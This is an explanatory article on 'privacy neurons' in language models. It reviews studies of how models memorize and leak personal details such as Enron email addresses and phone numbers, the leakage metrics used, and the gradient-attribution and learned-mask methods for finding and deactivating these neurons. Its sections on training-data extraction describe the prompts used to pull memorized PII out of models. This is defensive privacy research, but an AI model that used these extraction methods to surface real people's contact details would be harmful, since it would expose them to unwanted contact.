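# Privacy neurons in language models: finding the units that carry personal information and testing them by deactivation

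## What is a privacy neuron, and how is leakage measured?

A privacy neuron is a unit inside a language model that appears to help the model reproduce personal details from its training data. These details are usually called personally identifiable information (PII), which includes names, phone numbers, email addresses and anything else that identifies or belongs to a particular person. Language models learn by predicting text, much of it collected from the web, and they memorize some of it well enough to repeat it word for word. Researchers who study privacy neurons investigate where the model stores a personal detail and whether switching off a small number of units there removes it.

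A typical leak is short, such as an email address or a phone number. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models*, prompted GPT-Neo, an open model, with "the email address of", a person's name, and "is". Where the model had memorized the answer, it continued with that person's real address. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN* (short for detecting and editing privacy neurons), used sentences such as "My phone number is" followed by a real number. They hypothesized that private information "might be stored in specific neurons", which is the idea behind this line of research. If that is right, setting those few neurons to zero should make the number hard to extract without changing the rest of the model's behaviour. Setting the same number of randomly chosen neurons to zero should have much less effect on extraction.

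### Where a neuron sits in a transformer

These models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In BERT-base, the model Wu and colleagues used most, the vector has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers, each of which adds something to it. The model then converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-style models use these probabilities to choose the next token, while BERT uses them to fill in blanks in a sentence.

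Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at the end of "the email address of Jane Doe is" can take in the name. The feed-forward block, also known as the MLP, then works on each position separately. Leaving out some constant terms, it computes

FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, with aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x).

Here x is the incoming vector, and kᵢ and vᵢ are weight vectors fixed by training. The product kᵢ · x measures how well the input matches kᵢ, and the function f converts that match into a single number, aᵢ, which is the activation of neuron i. The activation scales a single output vector, vᵢ. Deactivating the neuron means setting aᵢ to zero, which removes vᵢ from the sum for every input. BERT-base has 3,072 such neurons per layer and 36,864 in total.

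Papers differ in what they count as a neuron. Wu and colleagues score only feed-forward activations. Chen and colleagues also look for privacy neurons in the query, key and value components of attention, so their percentages of "neurons" have a different denominator.

The formula also shows why researchers would look for a phone number in this part of the model. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2021) proposed reading the block as a lookup table, in which each key kᵢ responds to some pattern in the text and each value vᵢ raises the probability of certain tokens. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2022) applied this idea to facts. It scored neurons by their contribution to the correct word in a factual statement and called the high scorers knowledge neurons. Later researchers have disputed how well such scores identify where a fact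 is stored.

Wu and colleagues treated a phone number as another fact of this kind, but they had to change the scoring because the knowledge-neuron method scores one token at a time and a phone number spans several. The analogy is also loose because a model could handle phone numbers and well-known facts quite differently. A well-known fact appears in many documents and in many wordings, whereas a private phone number may appear only in one email signature, copied many times.

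### How much personal information is still extractable

In 2026, news outlets reported that chatbots had given people's phone numbers to strangers. Gizmodo (2026) relayed a report by Eileen Guo of MIT Technology Review about a software developer in Israel who started getting customer-service calls after Google's Gemini gave out his number. Pérez Colomé (2026), in *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no…*, described a man who received calls meant for cosmetic clinics and online pharmacies after Gemini and ChatGPT mistakenly gave out his number. Memorization is only a presumed cause in such cases, because a chatbot can also invent a number that happens to belong to someone or copy one from a web page it has just retrieved.

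Tests on open models give firmer evidence because researchers can often check the output against the training data. In *On the Privacy of LLMs*, Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with only an empty email header (blank "From", "To" and "Subject" lines). On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 distinct email addresses that appear in the Enron emails in the model's training data. Checking made a large difference for the smaller GPT-Neo-1.3B. Given prompts that asked outright for an address, it produced about 1,632 strings per run that looked like email addresses, but only 27 of them matched the training data.

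Which addresses the models leaked depended largely on how often those addresses occurred in the training data. Across all their runs, Makhlouf and colleagues recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once and 1,191 of the 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times. Model size also affected leakage. In one family of models that differ only in size, the blank header produced 6 real addresses per run at 160 million parameters and 263 at 1.4 billion.

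Newer models also leak personal information. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) gave models the 200 tokens that came before an email address, phone number or Twitter handle in web text. GPT-J-6B completed 726 of 4,695 email addresses and 495 of 3,000 phone numbers exactly. For Llama 3.2 3B, a multilingual model from Meta, the counts were 329 and 388. Meta has not confirmed that these passages were in its training data, although the exact completions suggest that at least some of them were. The Llama model still produced 195 email addresses when the prompts were translated into French. For the multilingual models, paraphrasing the English prompts reduced leakage more than translating them did, and only a quarter to a third of the leaked email addresses and handles still leaked after paraphrasing.

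Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) are much more sceptical in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, pointing out that a prompt often contains most of the answer. Someone who knows a person's name and employer can guess their email address, and so can a model. To control for this, they measured overlap, defined as the length of the longest string of characters shared by the prompt and the secret, divided by the length of the secret. They tested multilingual models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages. The largest model completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. For phone numbers, the average overlap was 0.85 in successful cases and 0.18 in failures. Many of the prompts in the successful cases already contained a fax number or an extension only a digit or two away from the target. When they used only low-overlap prompts, success fell to nearly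 zero in every language.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Addresses that occurred 14 times or more made up 83% of those that GPT-J and its relatives produced. A sample of ordinary web pages, like the one Luo and colleagues drew, may contain far fewer such heavily repeated addresses. The paraphrase result of Nazare and colleagues is also some evidence against the idea that models only guess, since a reworded passage keeps its topic and general meaning and should still support a good guess. But rewording may also remove a web address or a second phone number that had served as a cue. Together, the findings suggest that models do memorize personal details, chiefly those that the training data repeats many times, and that a raw count of correct completions overstates how many.

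The dispute matters for privacy neurons because every method for finding them starts from a string that the model has leaked. If the model assembled an email address from a name in the prompt and a company's usual format, the selected neurons may be ones that copy names or apply formats, and switching them off would reveal little about a stored record. Luo and colleagues raise this objection against recent work that edits models to remove leaked PII. It also applies to some extent to the earlier studies. In one case that Chen and colleagues report as a success, the model has to name the owner of an email address that already contains his first initial and surname.

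### Measures of leakage and of damage

A deactivation test must measure both how readily the model reveals the private information and how well it still works.

Exposure measures the first in bits. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues introduced it in *The Secret Sharer* (2019), and Wu and colleagues use it for phone numbers. The researcher fixes a set R of candidates, for example all numbers with a given count of digits, and has the model rank them by probability. Then

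exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ (rank of the true secret).

With 2²⁰ candidates (a little over a million) and the true number at rank 16, or 2⁴, the exposure is 20 − 4 = 16 bits. Each doubling of the rank lowers the exposure by one bit, so rank 32 gives 15 bits and rank 64 gives 14. The maximum here is 20 bits, when the true number ranks first. A model with no information about the secret would put it at a random rank, giving an average exposure of about 1.4 bits. Wu and colleagues' measurements fit this well. BERT's average exposure on 20 Enron phone numbers was 1.58 bits before it was trained on the emails and 15.74 bits afterwards.

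Exposure is measured on a logarithmic scale, which makes some results look better than they are. A drop of six bits multiplies the rank by 64, but if a phone number falls from first to 64th among a million candidates, someone can still find it by dialing 64 numbers. Exposure also depends on the size of the candidate set R, so figures from two studies are comparable only if their candidate sets are.

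Wu and colleagues use the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for names, because names do not come from a list of fixed-length candidates. For each token of a name, they find its rank among all the tokens the model might produce at that point and divide one by that rank, then average the results. A three-token name with ranks 1, 2 and 4 scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.58. The highest possible score is 1, when every token ranks first, but Wu and colleagues report 1.21 for the model trained on the emails and 1.15 after editing. These figures cannot be plain average ranks either, because the untrained model scores 0.87 and no rank is below 1. The results for names are therefore hard to interpret, and the evidence comes mainly from the phone numbers.

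Chen and colleagues use two other measures, both from work by Joel Jang and colleagues (2022) on making models forget. Memorization accuracy is the share of tokens in a passage that the model gets right as its first choice when it has the true text up to that point:

MA = (number of positions where the top prediction equals the true token) / (T − 1),

for a passage of T tokens. The model receives the correct text again after each mistake, so one wrong digit costs only one position. Extraction likelihood is closer to an actual attack. The researcher cuts the passage at some point, lets the model continue freely, and records what share of the n-token sequences in its continuation also occur in the true remainder. Averaging over all the cutting points gives the score. Because errors accumulate in free generation, extraction likelihood tends to be far lower. A GPT-Neo-1.3B that Chen and colleagues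 had trained on court cases scored 63.3% on memorization accuracy for personal details, and 2.45% on extraction likelihood. The same model can thus look like a serious risk or a slight one, depending on the column.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 3 means, roughly, that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. A rise in perplexity on ordinary text after an edit is a sign of general damage, while a rise on a private sentence means that the model has become less able to reproduce it. Wu and colleagues use perplexity in both ways, but they check for damage on held-out Enron emails, which tests only whether the model can still predict office correspondence.

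### The Enron and ECHR corpora

Two collections of text recur throughout this literature. One is the Enron corpus, about half a million emails by employees of the Enron Corporation that became public during an investigation by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. The emails contain many real names, signatures and phone numbers. The corpus is also part of the Pile, the public training set behind GPT-Neo, GPT-J and the Pythia models. According to Makhlouf and colleagues, no other public corpus combines plenty of real PII with a confirmed place in a model's training data, which largely explains Enron's popularity. The drawback is that many findings rest on emails from one American company, whose addresses often follow a single pattern.

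The ECHR corpus contains European Court of Human Rights case records, which describe applicants, witnesses, events and the laws at issue. Chen and colleagues used an automatic tagger on the text and counted persons, dates, places and laws as PII. Including laws is questionable because the name of a statute doesn't identify anyone, and results for that category reflect memorization of legal text more than privacy.

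Before looking for neurons, most researchers fine-tune the model, or train it further, on one of these corpora. They do this because they need secrets that they know the model has seen and can reproduce. An off-the-shelf BERT has almost no information about Enron phone numbers, with an exposure of 1.58 bits. Wu and colleagues therefore trained it on the emails for 20 epochs, or full passes over the data, and then kept the phone numbers whose exposure exceeded 15 bits. The off-the-shelf model also serves as a baseline for zero memorization. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo on the ECHR records but skipped the step for Enron, which was already in the model's original training data.

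Results from models that memorized personal information during ordinary pretraining, such as GPT-Neo on Enron, deserve more weight than results from fine-tuned models. Twenty passes over a small corpus late in training produce much stronger memorization than a single mention among billions of web pages. Fine-tuning might also concentrate the memorized information in places where ordinary pretraining would not. Wu and colleagues observed that the neurons they selected shifted towards BERT's upper layers over successive epochs.

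### Memorized data and refusals

Some papers use similar language for different neurons, ones that are supposed to represent the concept of privacy or control whether a model refuses a sensitive request.

Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Tug of War Within*, study what they call privacy awareness, the share of privacy-related requests that a model handles properly, for instance by declining to provide a social security number. They use "neuron" to mean a single entry in a weight matrix. Their method, SPIN (DEAN in an earlier version of the paper), scores each weight for its importance to answers about privacy and again for answers about fairness. It then sets to zero the weights that score highly on both, except those that matter for general ability. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, SPIN raised privacy awareness from 0.74 to 0.84 and fairness awareness from 0.67 to 0.75.

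Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Gate*, study models that take images as well as text. They are concerned with users who upload a photograph of a passport and ask for its number, which the model can disclose from the picture without having memorized anything. *Neural Gate* explicitly distinguishes this problem from the leakage of training data. The researchers wrote pairs of questions about the same object, one harmless (the type of passport) and one sensitive (its number). For each pair, they searched for a rescaling of one layer's output that turned the sensitive answer into a refusal while preserving the harmless one. Fewer than a tenth of the output's dimensions had to change sign in more than 30% of the samples. Neural Gate fine-tunes the model through those dimensions only, to make refusals more frequent.

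Both methods change which questions a model refuses to answer, but they don't test whether a phone number from the training data is still in the weights, where an attacker who gets around the refusals could extract it. From here on, "privacy neuron" means a neuron that a localization method has selected for its contribution to the output of memorized PII.

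## How does gradient attribution pick out privacy neurons?

The most direct way to test whether a neuron helps a model reproduce a phone number is to deactivate it and measure how far the number's probability falls. Testing every feed-forward neuron in BERT-base this way would take 36,864 runs of the model for each phone number. Gradient attribution estimates the same fall from far fewer runs. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one internal value changes slightly, and a single backward pass yields the gradients for all neurons at once. DEPN, the method of Wu and colleagues, uses gradient attribution to rank neurons.

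For their main experiment, Wu and colleagues scored each neuron in their Enron-trained BERT-base by how much it contributed to predicting the 20 memorized phone numbers from the surrounding text. Then they set 200 neurons to zero, about 0.5% of the total. They also applied the method to 20 names, which occurred in 126 sentences, and to 100 randomly chosen sentences.

### From one token to a whole phone number

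The knowledge-neuron score from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) covers a single token, such as "Dublin" after "The capital of Ireland is". Scoring only the first digit of a phone number would be of little use, since Enron had its headquarters in Houston, where every number with the area code 713 starts with a 7.

DEPN therefore scores neurons against the probability of the whole secret. If X is the surrounding text and Y is a secret made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, then

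P(Y | X) = P(y₁ | X) × P(y₂ | X) × … × P(yₙ | X).

Suppose a secret has four digits and the model gives each correct digit a probability of 0.9. The product of these probabilities is about 0.66. If deactivating a neuron lowers one of them to 0.1, the product drops to about 0.07. A neuron that matters for only one digit can therefore get a high score, which makes sense because one wrong digit makes the whole number wrong.

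BERT can fill in all the blanks at once, so the probability of each missing token depends only on the surrounding text. GPT-style models produce one token after another. For these models, the same research group published a successor to DEPN called APNEAP (augmented privacy neuron editing via activation patching) in *Mitigating Privacy Seesaw in Large Language Models* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2024). In APNEAP, the probability of each token also depends on the tokens before it.

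### Scoring one neuron

To score a neuron, Wu and colleagues start from β, the value it takes when the model reads the text normally. They reset the neuron to one twentieth of β and compute the gradient of P(Y | X) with respect to it. They repeat this at two twentieths, three twentieths and so on up to β itself, add up the 20 gradients and multiply the sum by β/20. With m = 20 steps, and P′(a) for the gradient when the neuron has the value a,

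score = (β/m) × [P′(β/m) + P′(2β/m) + … + P′(β)].

Each gradient is a slope, and a slope times the width of a step gives roughly the rise over that step. The sum therefore approximates the whole rise in probability as the neuron goes from zero to its normal value:

score ≈ P(β) − P(0).

P(0) is the probability of the secret when the neuron is at zero, so deactivating a neuron with a high score should make the secret much less likely.

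As a toy example, take a neuron with a normal value of 2, and suppose that the probability of the secret depends on the neuron's value a as P(a) = 0.9 − 0.2(2 − a)². The probability is 0.9 in the intact model and 0.1 with the neuron at zero, so the true effect of deactivation is 0.8. With four steps instead of 20, the calculation looks like this:

| Neuron's value | Probability of the secret | Gradient |
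|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.2 |
| 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.0 |

The gradients add up to 1.2, and multiplying by 2/4 gives a score of 0.6. This is below the exact value of 0.8 because each gradient comes from the far end of its step, where the curve is flatter. With 20 steps, the score is 0.76.

### Why one gradient may not be enough

The gradient is zero in the last row of the table. A researcher who computed the gradient only once, at the neuron's normal value, would conclude that the neuron had no influence, although deactivating it removes most of the secret's probability. This flattening is called saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which sums gradients along a path, partly to deal with it. Their example is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from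 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, yet the input accounts for the entire rise.

Memorized secrets are likely to cause saturation because a probability cannot exceed 1. Once a model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.999, increasing that digit's score hardly changes the probability, so the gradient is close to zero for every neuron, including those that produced the high score. Reducing a neuron's activation towards zero may lower the probability to a range where the gradient is informative.

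It is less clear how much the extra steps matter in practice. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, shifted the activations of randomly chosen neurons in small steps and recorded the probability of the correct answer to a factual question. For shifts of up to two units, the probability changed almost linearly for about 92% of the neurons in BERT-base. When the change is linear, the gradient is constant, so a single gradient times β would give the same score as 20 of them. It would also be much faster. On Llama 2 7B, the plain gradient took 0.15 seconds on average, while integrated gradients took 19.3. But the experiment tested facts rather than heavily memorized phone numbers, and a random sample of neurons mostly misses the few with large effects, where saturation would do the most harm. The 20 steps therefore seem a sensible precaution for privacy neurons, though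 perhaps a slow one.

### Two problems in the published formulas

Wu and colleagues first write the score as an integral, the continuous version of the sum:

score = β × ∫₀^β P′(a) da.

This appears to count the neuron's value twice. The integral from 0 to β already equals P(β) − P(0), and the β in front multiplies it again. The toy neuron would score 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, while a neuron with a normal value of 0.5 and exactly the same effect on the secret would score 0.4. A neuron with a negative normal value would even get the wrong sign. The correct form, which Dai and colleagues had already used, lets a fraction t run from 0 to 1:

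score = β × ∫₀¹ P′(tβ) dt.

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2025) also write the integral with β twice in *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons*. The repeated β also appears in the appendix on APNEAP and apparently in *Leaking LoRa* (2025), a paper on password leaks. It probably did no harm to the experiments, because the 20-step sum that DEPN uses to approximate the integral contains β only once.

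The other problem arises when Wu and colleagues break the probability of the whole secret into the probabilities of its tokens. Their final formula sums the gradients of the token probabilities, each divided by the probability itself. This sum is the gradient of log P(Y | X), because dividing a function's gradient by the function gives the gradient of its logarithm, and the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. They present it as equal to the gradient of P(Y | X), but to get that gradient they would have to multiply the sum by P(Y | X) at every step. Without that factor, the score approximates log P(β) − log P(0).

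Using the logarithm instead of the plain probability makes little difference when ranking neurons on a single text. P(β) is the probability in the intact model, which is the same for every neuron, so both versions rank the neuron with the lowest P(0) first. But the logarithm is harder to approximate. For the toy neuron, the exact value is 2.20 and 20 steps give 1.85, an error of about 16%, compared with 5% for the plain probability.

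The appendix on APNEAP has another version, which sums the gradients of the token probabilities without dividing each by its token's probability. This can change the ranking. Suppose deactivating one neuron lowers the probability of a digit from 0.9 to 0.5, and deactivating a second neuron lowers the probability of a different digit from 0.01 to 0.0001. In the undivided version, the first neuron scores 0.4 and the second about 0.01. With logarithms, the second scores nearly eight times as much as the first. *knowledge neurons*, an open-source replication of Dai and colleagues' work, averages over tokens for GPT models, which gives the same ranking as the undivided sum. Two studies that both use "gradient attribution" may therefore select somewhat different neurons from the same model.

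### Choosing neurons across several texts

The scores so far concern one secret at a time. To protect several at once, Wu and colleagues use the scores from each text to assign votes to neurons, then deactivate the z neurons with the most votes. They set z to 200 for BERT-base, 100 for a smaller BERT and 400 for a larger one. When they had more phone numbers to remove from BERT-base, they raised z to 500 for 100 numbers and 2,000 for 1,000 numbers. In *DEPN for BERT*, the notes to the published code, the GitHub user flamewei123 recommends erasing 10 to 200 neurons for phone numbers and names, and 200 to 500 for random text.

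APNEAP replaces the fixed number with two thresholds. A neuron counts as active for a text if its score is above about 10% of that text's highest score. Wu and colleagues then keep the neurons that are active in more than about half of the texts. The following example uses made-up scores for four texts, given as percentages of each text's highest score.

| Neuron | Text 1 | Text 2 | Text 3 | Text 4 |
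|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 100 | 45 |
| B | 15 | 100 | 8 | 12 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 6 | 100 |
| D | 12 | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| E | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With thresholds of 10% and 50%, the rule selects A and B. Lowering the first threshold to 5% adds E, which matters little for any text. If the first threshold stays at 10%, raising the second to 80% leaves only A, and lowering it to 20% selects A, B, C and D. Depending on the thresholds, the same scores can yield anywhere from one to five privacy neurons.

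In real models, too, the number of neurons selected depends on the threshold. By changing it, Wu and colleagues obtained sets of just over 10, 200, 400 and 2,500 neurons for the same phone numbers in GPT-2. Dong and colleagues used a 10% threshold on larger models and selected 2,166 neurons for English in Llama 3.1 8B and 1,763 in Llama 3.2 3B. They give the second threshold as 40% in one passage and 50% in another, so it is unclear which setting produced these counts. Outside privacy research, *Pre-training vs. Fine-tuning* (2025), a study of search models, uses the same 10% rule for what the researchers call a "coarse selection" of active neurons.

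The thresholds also make the choice between probability and log-probability matter. Suppose the intact model gives a secret a probability of 0.9, deactivating the top neuron lowers this to 0.01, and deactivating another neuron lowers it to 0.8. The second neuron's score is 11% of the top score when measured by probability, which passes the 10% threshold, but less than 3% when measured by log-probability, which does not.

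Dai and colleagues first used the rule to find neurons that express facts, rather than privacy neurons. For each fact, they wrote several prompts and kept the neurons that scored above 20% of the maximum and were shared by most of the prompts. This should remove neurons that respond to the wording of one prompt and leave those that express the fact. They first required 70% of the prompts to share a neuron, then adjusted this figure until the average number of neurons was between two and five. Their average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact therefore largely reflects this target range.

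In APNEAP the texts contain different people's phone numbers, so the neurons they share can't be specific to any one number. Neuron C in the table is by far the most important for text 4, as one would expect if the model stored that number in its own neurons. The rule discards it because it contributes little to the other three texts. The remaining neurons are more likely to serve phone numbers in general, for example by producing digits after "call me at". DEPN's voting also favours shared neurons, though less strictly. Favouring shared neurons may help protect many people at once, but it makes the selected neurons weak evidence that the model stores each person's details in a few dedicated neurons.

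### What the score can miss

Even a perfectly computed score only predicts the effect of deactivating one neuron. If two neurons promote the same digit and either is enough, removing one changes almost nothing. Both may therefore score near zero, even though removing them together would erase the digit. The effects of single neurons also don't add up exactly when researchers change many at once. When Zhao and colleagues used single-neuron gradients to predict the effect of shifting whole groups of neurons by up to 0.5, the predictions became less accurate as the groups grew, though their correlation with the actual effects was still at least 0.7 for 4,096 neurons. Deactivation is often a bigger change than those shifts.

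Researchers also probably scale all the neurons in a layer together when they compute the score, rather than one at a time as the formula implies. Dai and colleagues reported that finding the neurons for a fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds. Scaling every neuron in BERT-base separately would have required more than 6.6 million gradient computations in that time, so they almost certainly scaled each layer's neurons together, and DEPN borrows its approximation from them. In that case, the scores within a layer add up to the effect of deactivating the whole layer, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Two interchangeable neurons in the same layer would then share the credit, but a single neuron's score would no longer equal the effect of removing it alone.

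Starting the path at zero also affects the result. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend starting from a neutral point, such as a black image for an image classifier. Zero is neutral for a neuron that is usually inactive, but suppose the toy neuron has a value of 1.5 on almost any text and rises to 2 on the secret. A path starting at 1.5 would give it a score of 0.05 instead of 0.8, because most of its effect on the secret comes from activity unrelated to the secret.

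Some neurons are highly active whatever the text. When Dai and colleagues picked the most active neurons for a fact, those neurons had an average activation of 2.47 on sentences about the fact and 2.24 on random text. The neurons they found with integrated gradients averaged 0.49 and roughly zero. Pairs of facts about different relations also shared far fewer neurons under gradient attribution, an average of 0.09 compared with 1.92 for the most active neurons. This is good evidence that the attribution score can avoid neurons that are always active. But Dai and colleagues also filtered their neurons using varied prompts for the same fact, a step that neither DEPN nor APNEAP includes.

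Both privacy methods also require leaks that the researcher already knows about, since the score is computed for one particular secret. In the APNEAP experiments, GPT-2 had memorized 93 of the 27,450 phone numbers after fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues used only 22 of those 93 to search for neurons, to imitate a developer who has discovered only the worst leaks. They then had GPT-4 write imitations of the texts containing these numbers to enlarge the sample. GPT-2 hasn't memorized the invented phone numbers, so a neuron that makes one more likely is probably contributing to the format. Adding such texts may give broader protection, but it makes the selection less specific to neurons that store real people's details.

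The score's main weakness as evidence about storage is that it measures only how much a neuron contributes to the secret. A neuron that the model uses in every sentence, for instance to keep the grammar correct, can also score highly on a phone number. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) tested five methods, including integrated gradients, and found that the neurons selected for one memorized passage also mattered for others. One remedy is to score ordinary text too and penalize neurons that matter for both. WAGLE, which *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) compares with DEPN, does something similar by combining gradients from text the model should forget with gradients from text it should retain. DEPN makes no such comparison, so a neuron with a high score may contribute just as much to other text.

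## How do learned masks and reference models pick out privacy neurons?

Two later methods check, as part of the search for privacy neurons, whether ordinary text also depends on them, which Wu and colleagues don't do. Chen and colleagues train a mask, a set of switches for neurons, to make personal details unlikely while keeping the rest of the text likely. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces JEPA-PRUNE, which compares the leaking model with a second model trained on the same records without the personal details.

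### A gate for every neuron

A mask gives each neuron a gate, a number that multiplies the neuron's weights. A gate of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, and a gate of 0 deactivates it. Chen and colleagues put gates on the query, key and value components of attention and on the feed-forward block. They freeze the model's weights, so training changes only the gates.

Trying every mask is impractical, because even 20 gates have more than a million possible settings. Gradients don't help directly either, since a gate that can only be 0 or 1 has no slope to follow. Chen and colleagues use a method from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017), which was developed to shrink neural networks by switching off unneeded parts. The gates are random, and training gradually adjusts how likely each one is to be open. Louizos and colleagues named the resulting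 distribution of gate values "hard concrete".

To draw a gate, the program picks a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((log(u / (1 − u)) + log α) / β)

gate = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1)).

The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each neuron has its own log α, the only value training adjusts, and a higher log α makes the gate more likely to be open. The constant β, called the temperature, controls how tightly the values of s cluster near 0 and 1. The second line stretches s to a range from −0.1 to 1.1, then sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so a gate can be exactly 0 or 1.

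Chen and colleagues set β to 0.025 and give the starting value of α as 2. They probably mean log α, because subtracting gradients from α itself could make it negative, and negative numbers have no logarithm. On that reading, three draws for an untrained gate might look like this:

| Random number u | s | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | almost 1 | 1 |
| 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| 0.05 | almost 0 | 0 |

At the start of training, a gate is fully open in 87% of draws, closed in 11% and partly open in a little over 1%. Only a partly open gate receives a gradient from the model's predictions, because the cut-off makes the function flat everywhere else. Each gate therefore receives this gradient in roughly one step out of 80. Louizos and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients are sparse but don't expect this to cause problems. In their illustration, though, the temperature β is 0.5 and about half of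 the draws fall between 0 and 1. The much lower temperature that Chen and colleagues chose makes the gates behave more like on/off switches during training, but probably also makes the search noisier.

After training, the program drops the random number and sets each gate to 1.2σ(log α) − 0.1, with the same cut-offs. The gate is exactly 0 only if log α is below about −2.4, and exactly 1 only if it is above about 2.4. Values in between leave the neuron partly active. Chen and colleagues describe the gates as almost 0 or 1, but they don't give a threshold for counting a partly active neuron as a privacy neuron.

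### The three loss terms

Training adjusts the gates to lower a number called the loss. Chen and colleagues alternate between two losses and add the same penalty to both.

The first loss covers only the PII. For a secret with the tokens y₁ to yₙ, it is

L₁ = log P(y₁ | preceding text) + … + log P(yₙ | preceding text).

Lowering L₁ makes the secret less likely. Ordinary language model training minimizes the same expression with a minus sign in front, so lowering L₁ reverses that training for the PII tokens.

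The second loss is the ordinary one, taken over all T tokens of the text:

L₂ = −[log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(x_T | preceding text)].

Lowering L₂ preserves the model's ability to predict text. Without L₂, the easiest way to lower L₁ would be to close gates until the model could no longer produce sensible text.

The penalty is there to keep the number of closed gates small:

R = −(average probability that a gate is open).

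A gate is open with probability σ(log α + 0.06), where the 0.06 comes from β and the stretching. Louizos and colleagues use this expression as a penalty without the minus sign, because they want to close as many gates as possible. Chen and colleagues add the minus sign, so a gate stays open unless the benefit of closing it outweighs the penalty.

Chen and colleagues multiply R by a constant η, which they set to 5 after trying several values. Closing another 1% of the gates then adds 0.05 to the loss, which is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a secret by more than about 5%. A higher η gives a smaller set of neurons, so the number of privacy neurons depends partly on this setting, as it does on the thresholds in APNEAP.

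### One training step

Suppose a court record contains a two-token name. The program draws a value for every gate, multiplies the weights by the gates and runs the frozen model on the record. With this draw, the model gives the two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so L₁ is log 0.8 + log 0.5, or −0.92. The gates are open with an average probability of 0.89, so the penalty is 5 × (−0.89), or −4.43, and the total loss is −5.35.

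Next, the program computes the gradient of this total with respect to every log α. If a partly open gate belongs to a neuron that supports the name, the update lowers its log α, which makes the gate more likely to be closed in later draws. For gates that were drawn fully open or fully closed, only the penalty affects the update, and it moves them slightly towards open.

The program then draws new gates and takes a step on L₂ plus the penalty. This step raises log α for neurons that help to predict the text. The gate of a neuron that supports both the name and many ordinary words gets pushed in both directions and will probably stay open, while the gate of a neuron that matters mostly for the name will tend to close. The program repeats this cycle through the whole corpus, usually several times.

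However, the program can't be computing exactly the published formulas. L₂ covers every token in the text, including the PII, so each PII token appears in L₁ + L₂ once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Over a pair of steps on the same text, the two effects on the PII would roughly cancel out. Since the masks do make PII less likely, the program presumably averages each loss over its tokens or leaves the PII out of L₂. With averaging, a two-token name in a 20-token text would count ten times as much in L₁ as in L₂, so training would still make the name less likely.

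### Neurons that matter together

A mask can find interchangeable neurons, which scores for single neurons can miss. Suppose neurons A and B are in different layers, and the model gives the next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.9 as long as either one is active, but only 0.1 when both are deactivated.

During mask training, each gate starts with an 11% chance of being closed. In about a fifth of the draws exactly one of the two is closed, and the digit then depends entirely on the other. If p and q are the chances that A and B are closed, the average log-probability of the digit is

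log 0.9 − 2.2 × p × q.

Increasing p lowers this average by 2.2q times the increase. The pull towards closing A is therefore weak at the start (0.25, when q is 0.11) and rises to 1.1 once B is closed half the time (q = 0.5). Closing either gate strengthens the pull to close the other, so both can end up closed unless the penalty and L₂ hold them open.

Joint training can also select neurons unrelated to the secret. Suppose closing A makes the model overuse a common word, and closing a third neuron, C, corrects this. The mask may then include C, even though C never contributed to the phone number. Chen and colleagues deactivate all the neurons in the mask together, so a successful test does not show that each one carries personal information.

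### Why a mask needs a test on unseen items

DEPN scores neurons without using the outcome of deactivating them together, so if deactivating the selected neurons makes a phone number hard to extract, the result confirms a prediction. Training a mask, by contrast, involves trying thousands of combinations of deactivated neurons and keeping what works, so a low probability for the same phone numbers afterwards shows mainly that the optimization succeeded. With a gate for every neuron and a limited number of secrets, a mask might succeed by disrupting those particular sentences in ways that have little to do with how the model stores them.

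A mask can be learned from some people's details and tested on other people's, along with ordinary text from outside the training set. If the unseen details also become hard to extract, the mask has picked out something they share, perhaps neurons that handle email addresses in general. If only the training items become hard to extract, the neurons may be specific to those records, or the mask may have overfitted. Learning a second mask from new random draws would help distinguish these two cases, since neurons that really store the records should be selected again. Chen and colleagues don't describe using separate PII to learn and test their masks.

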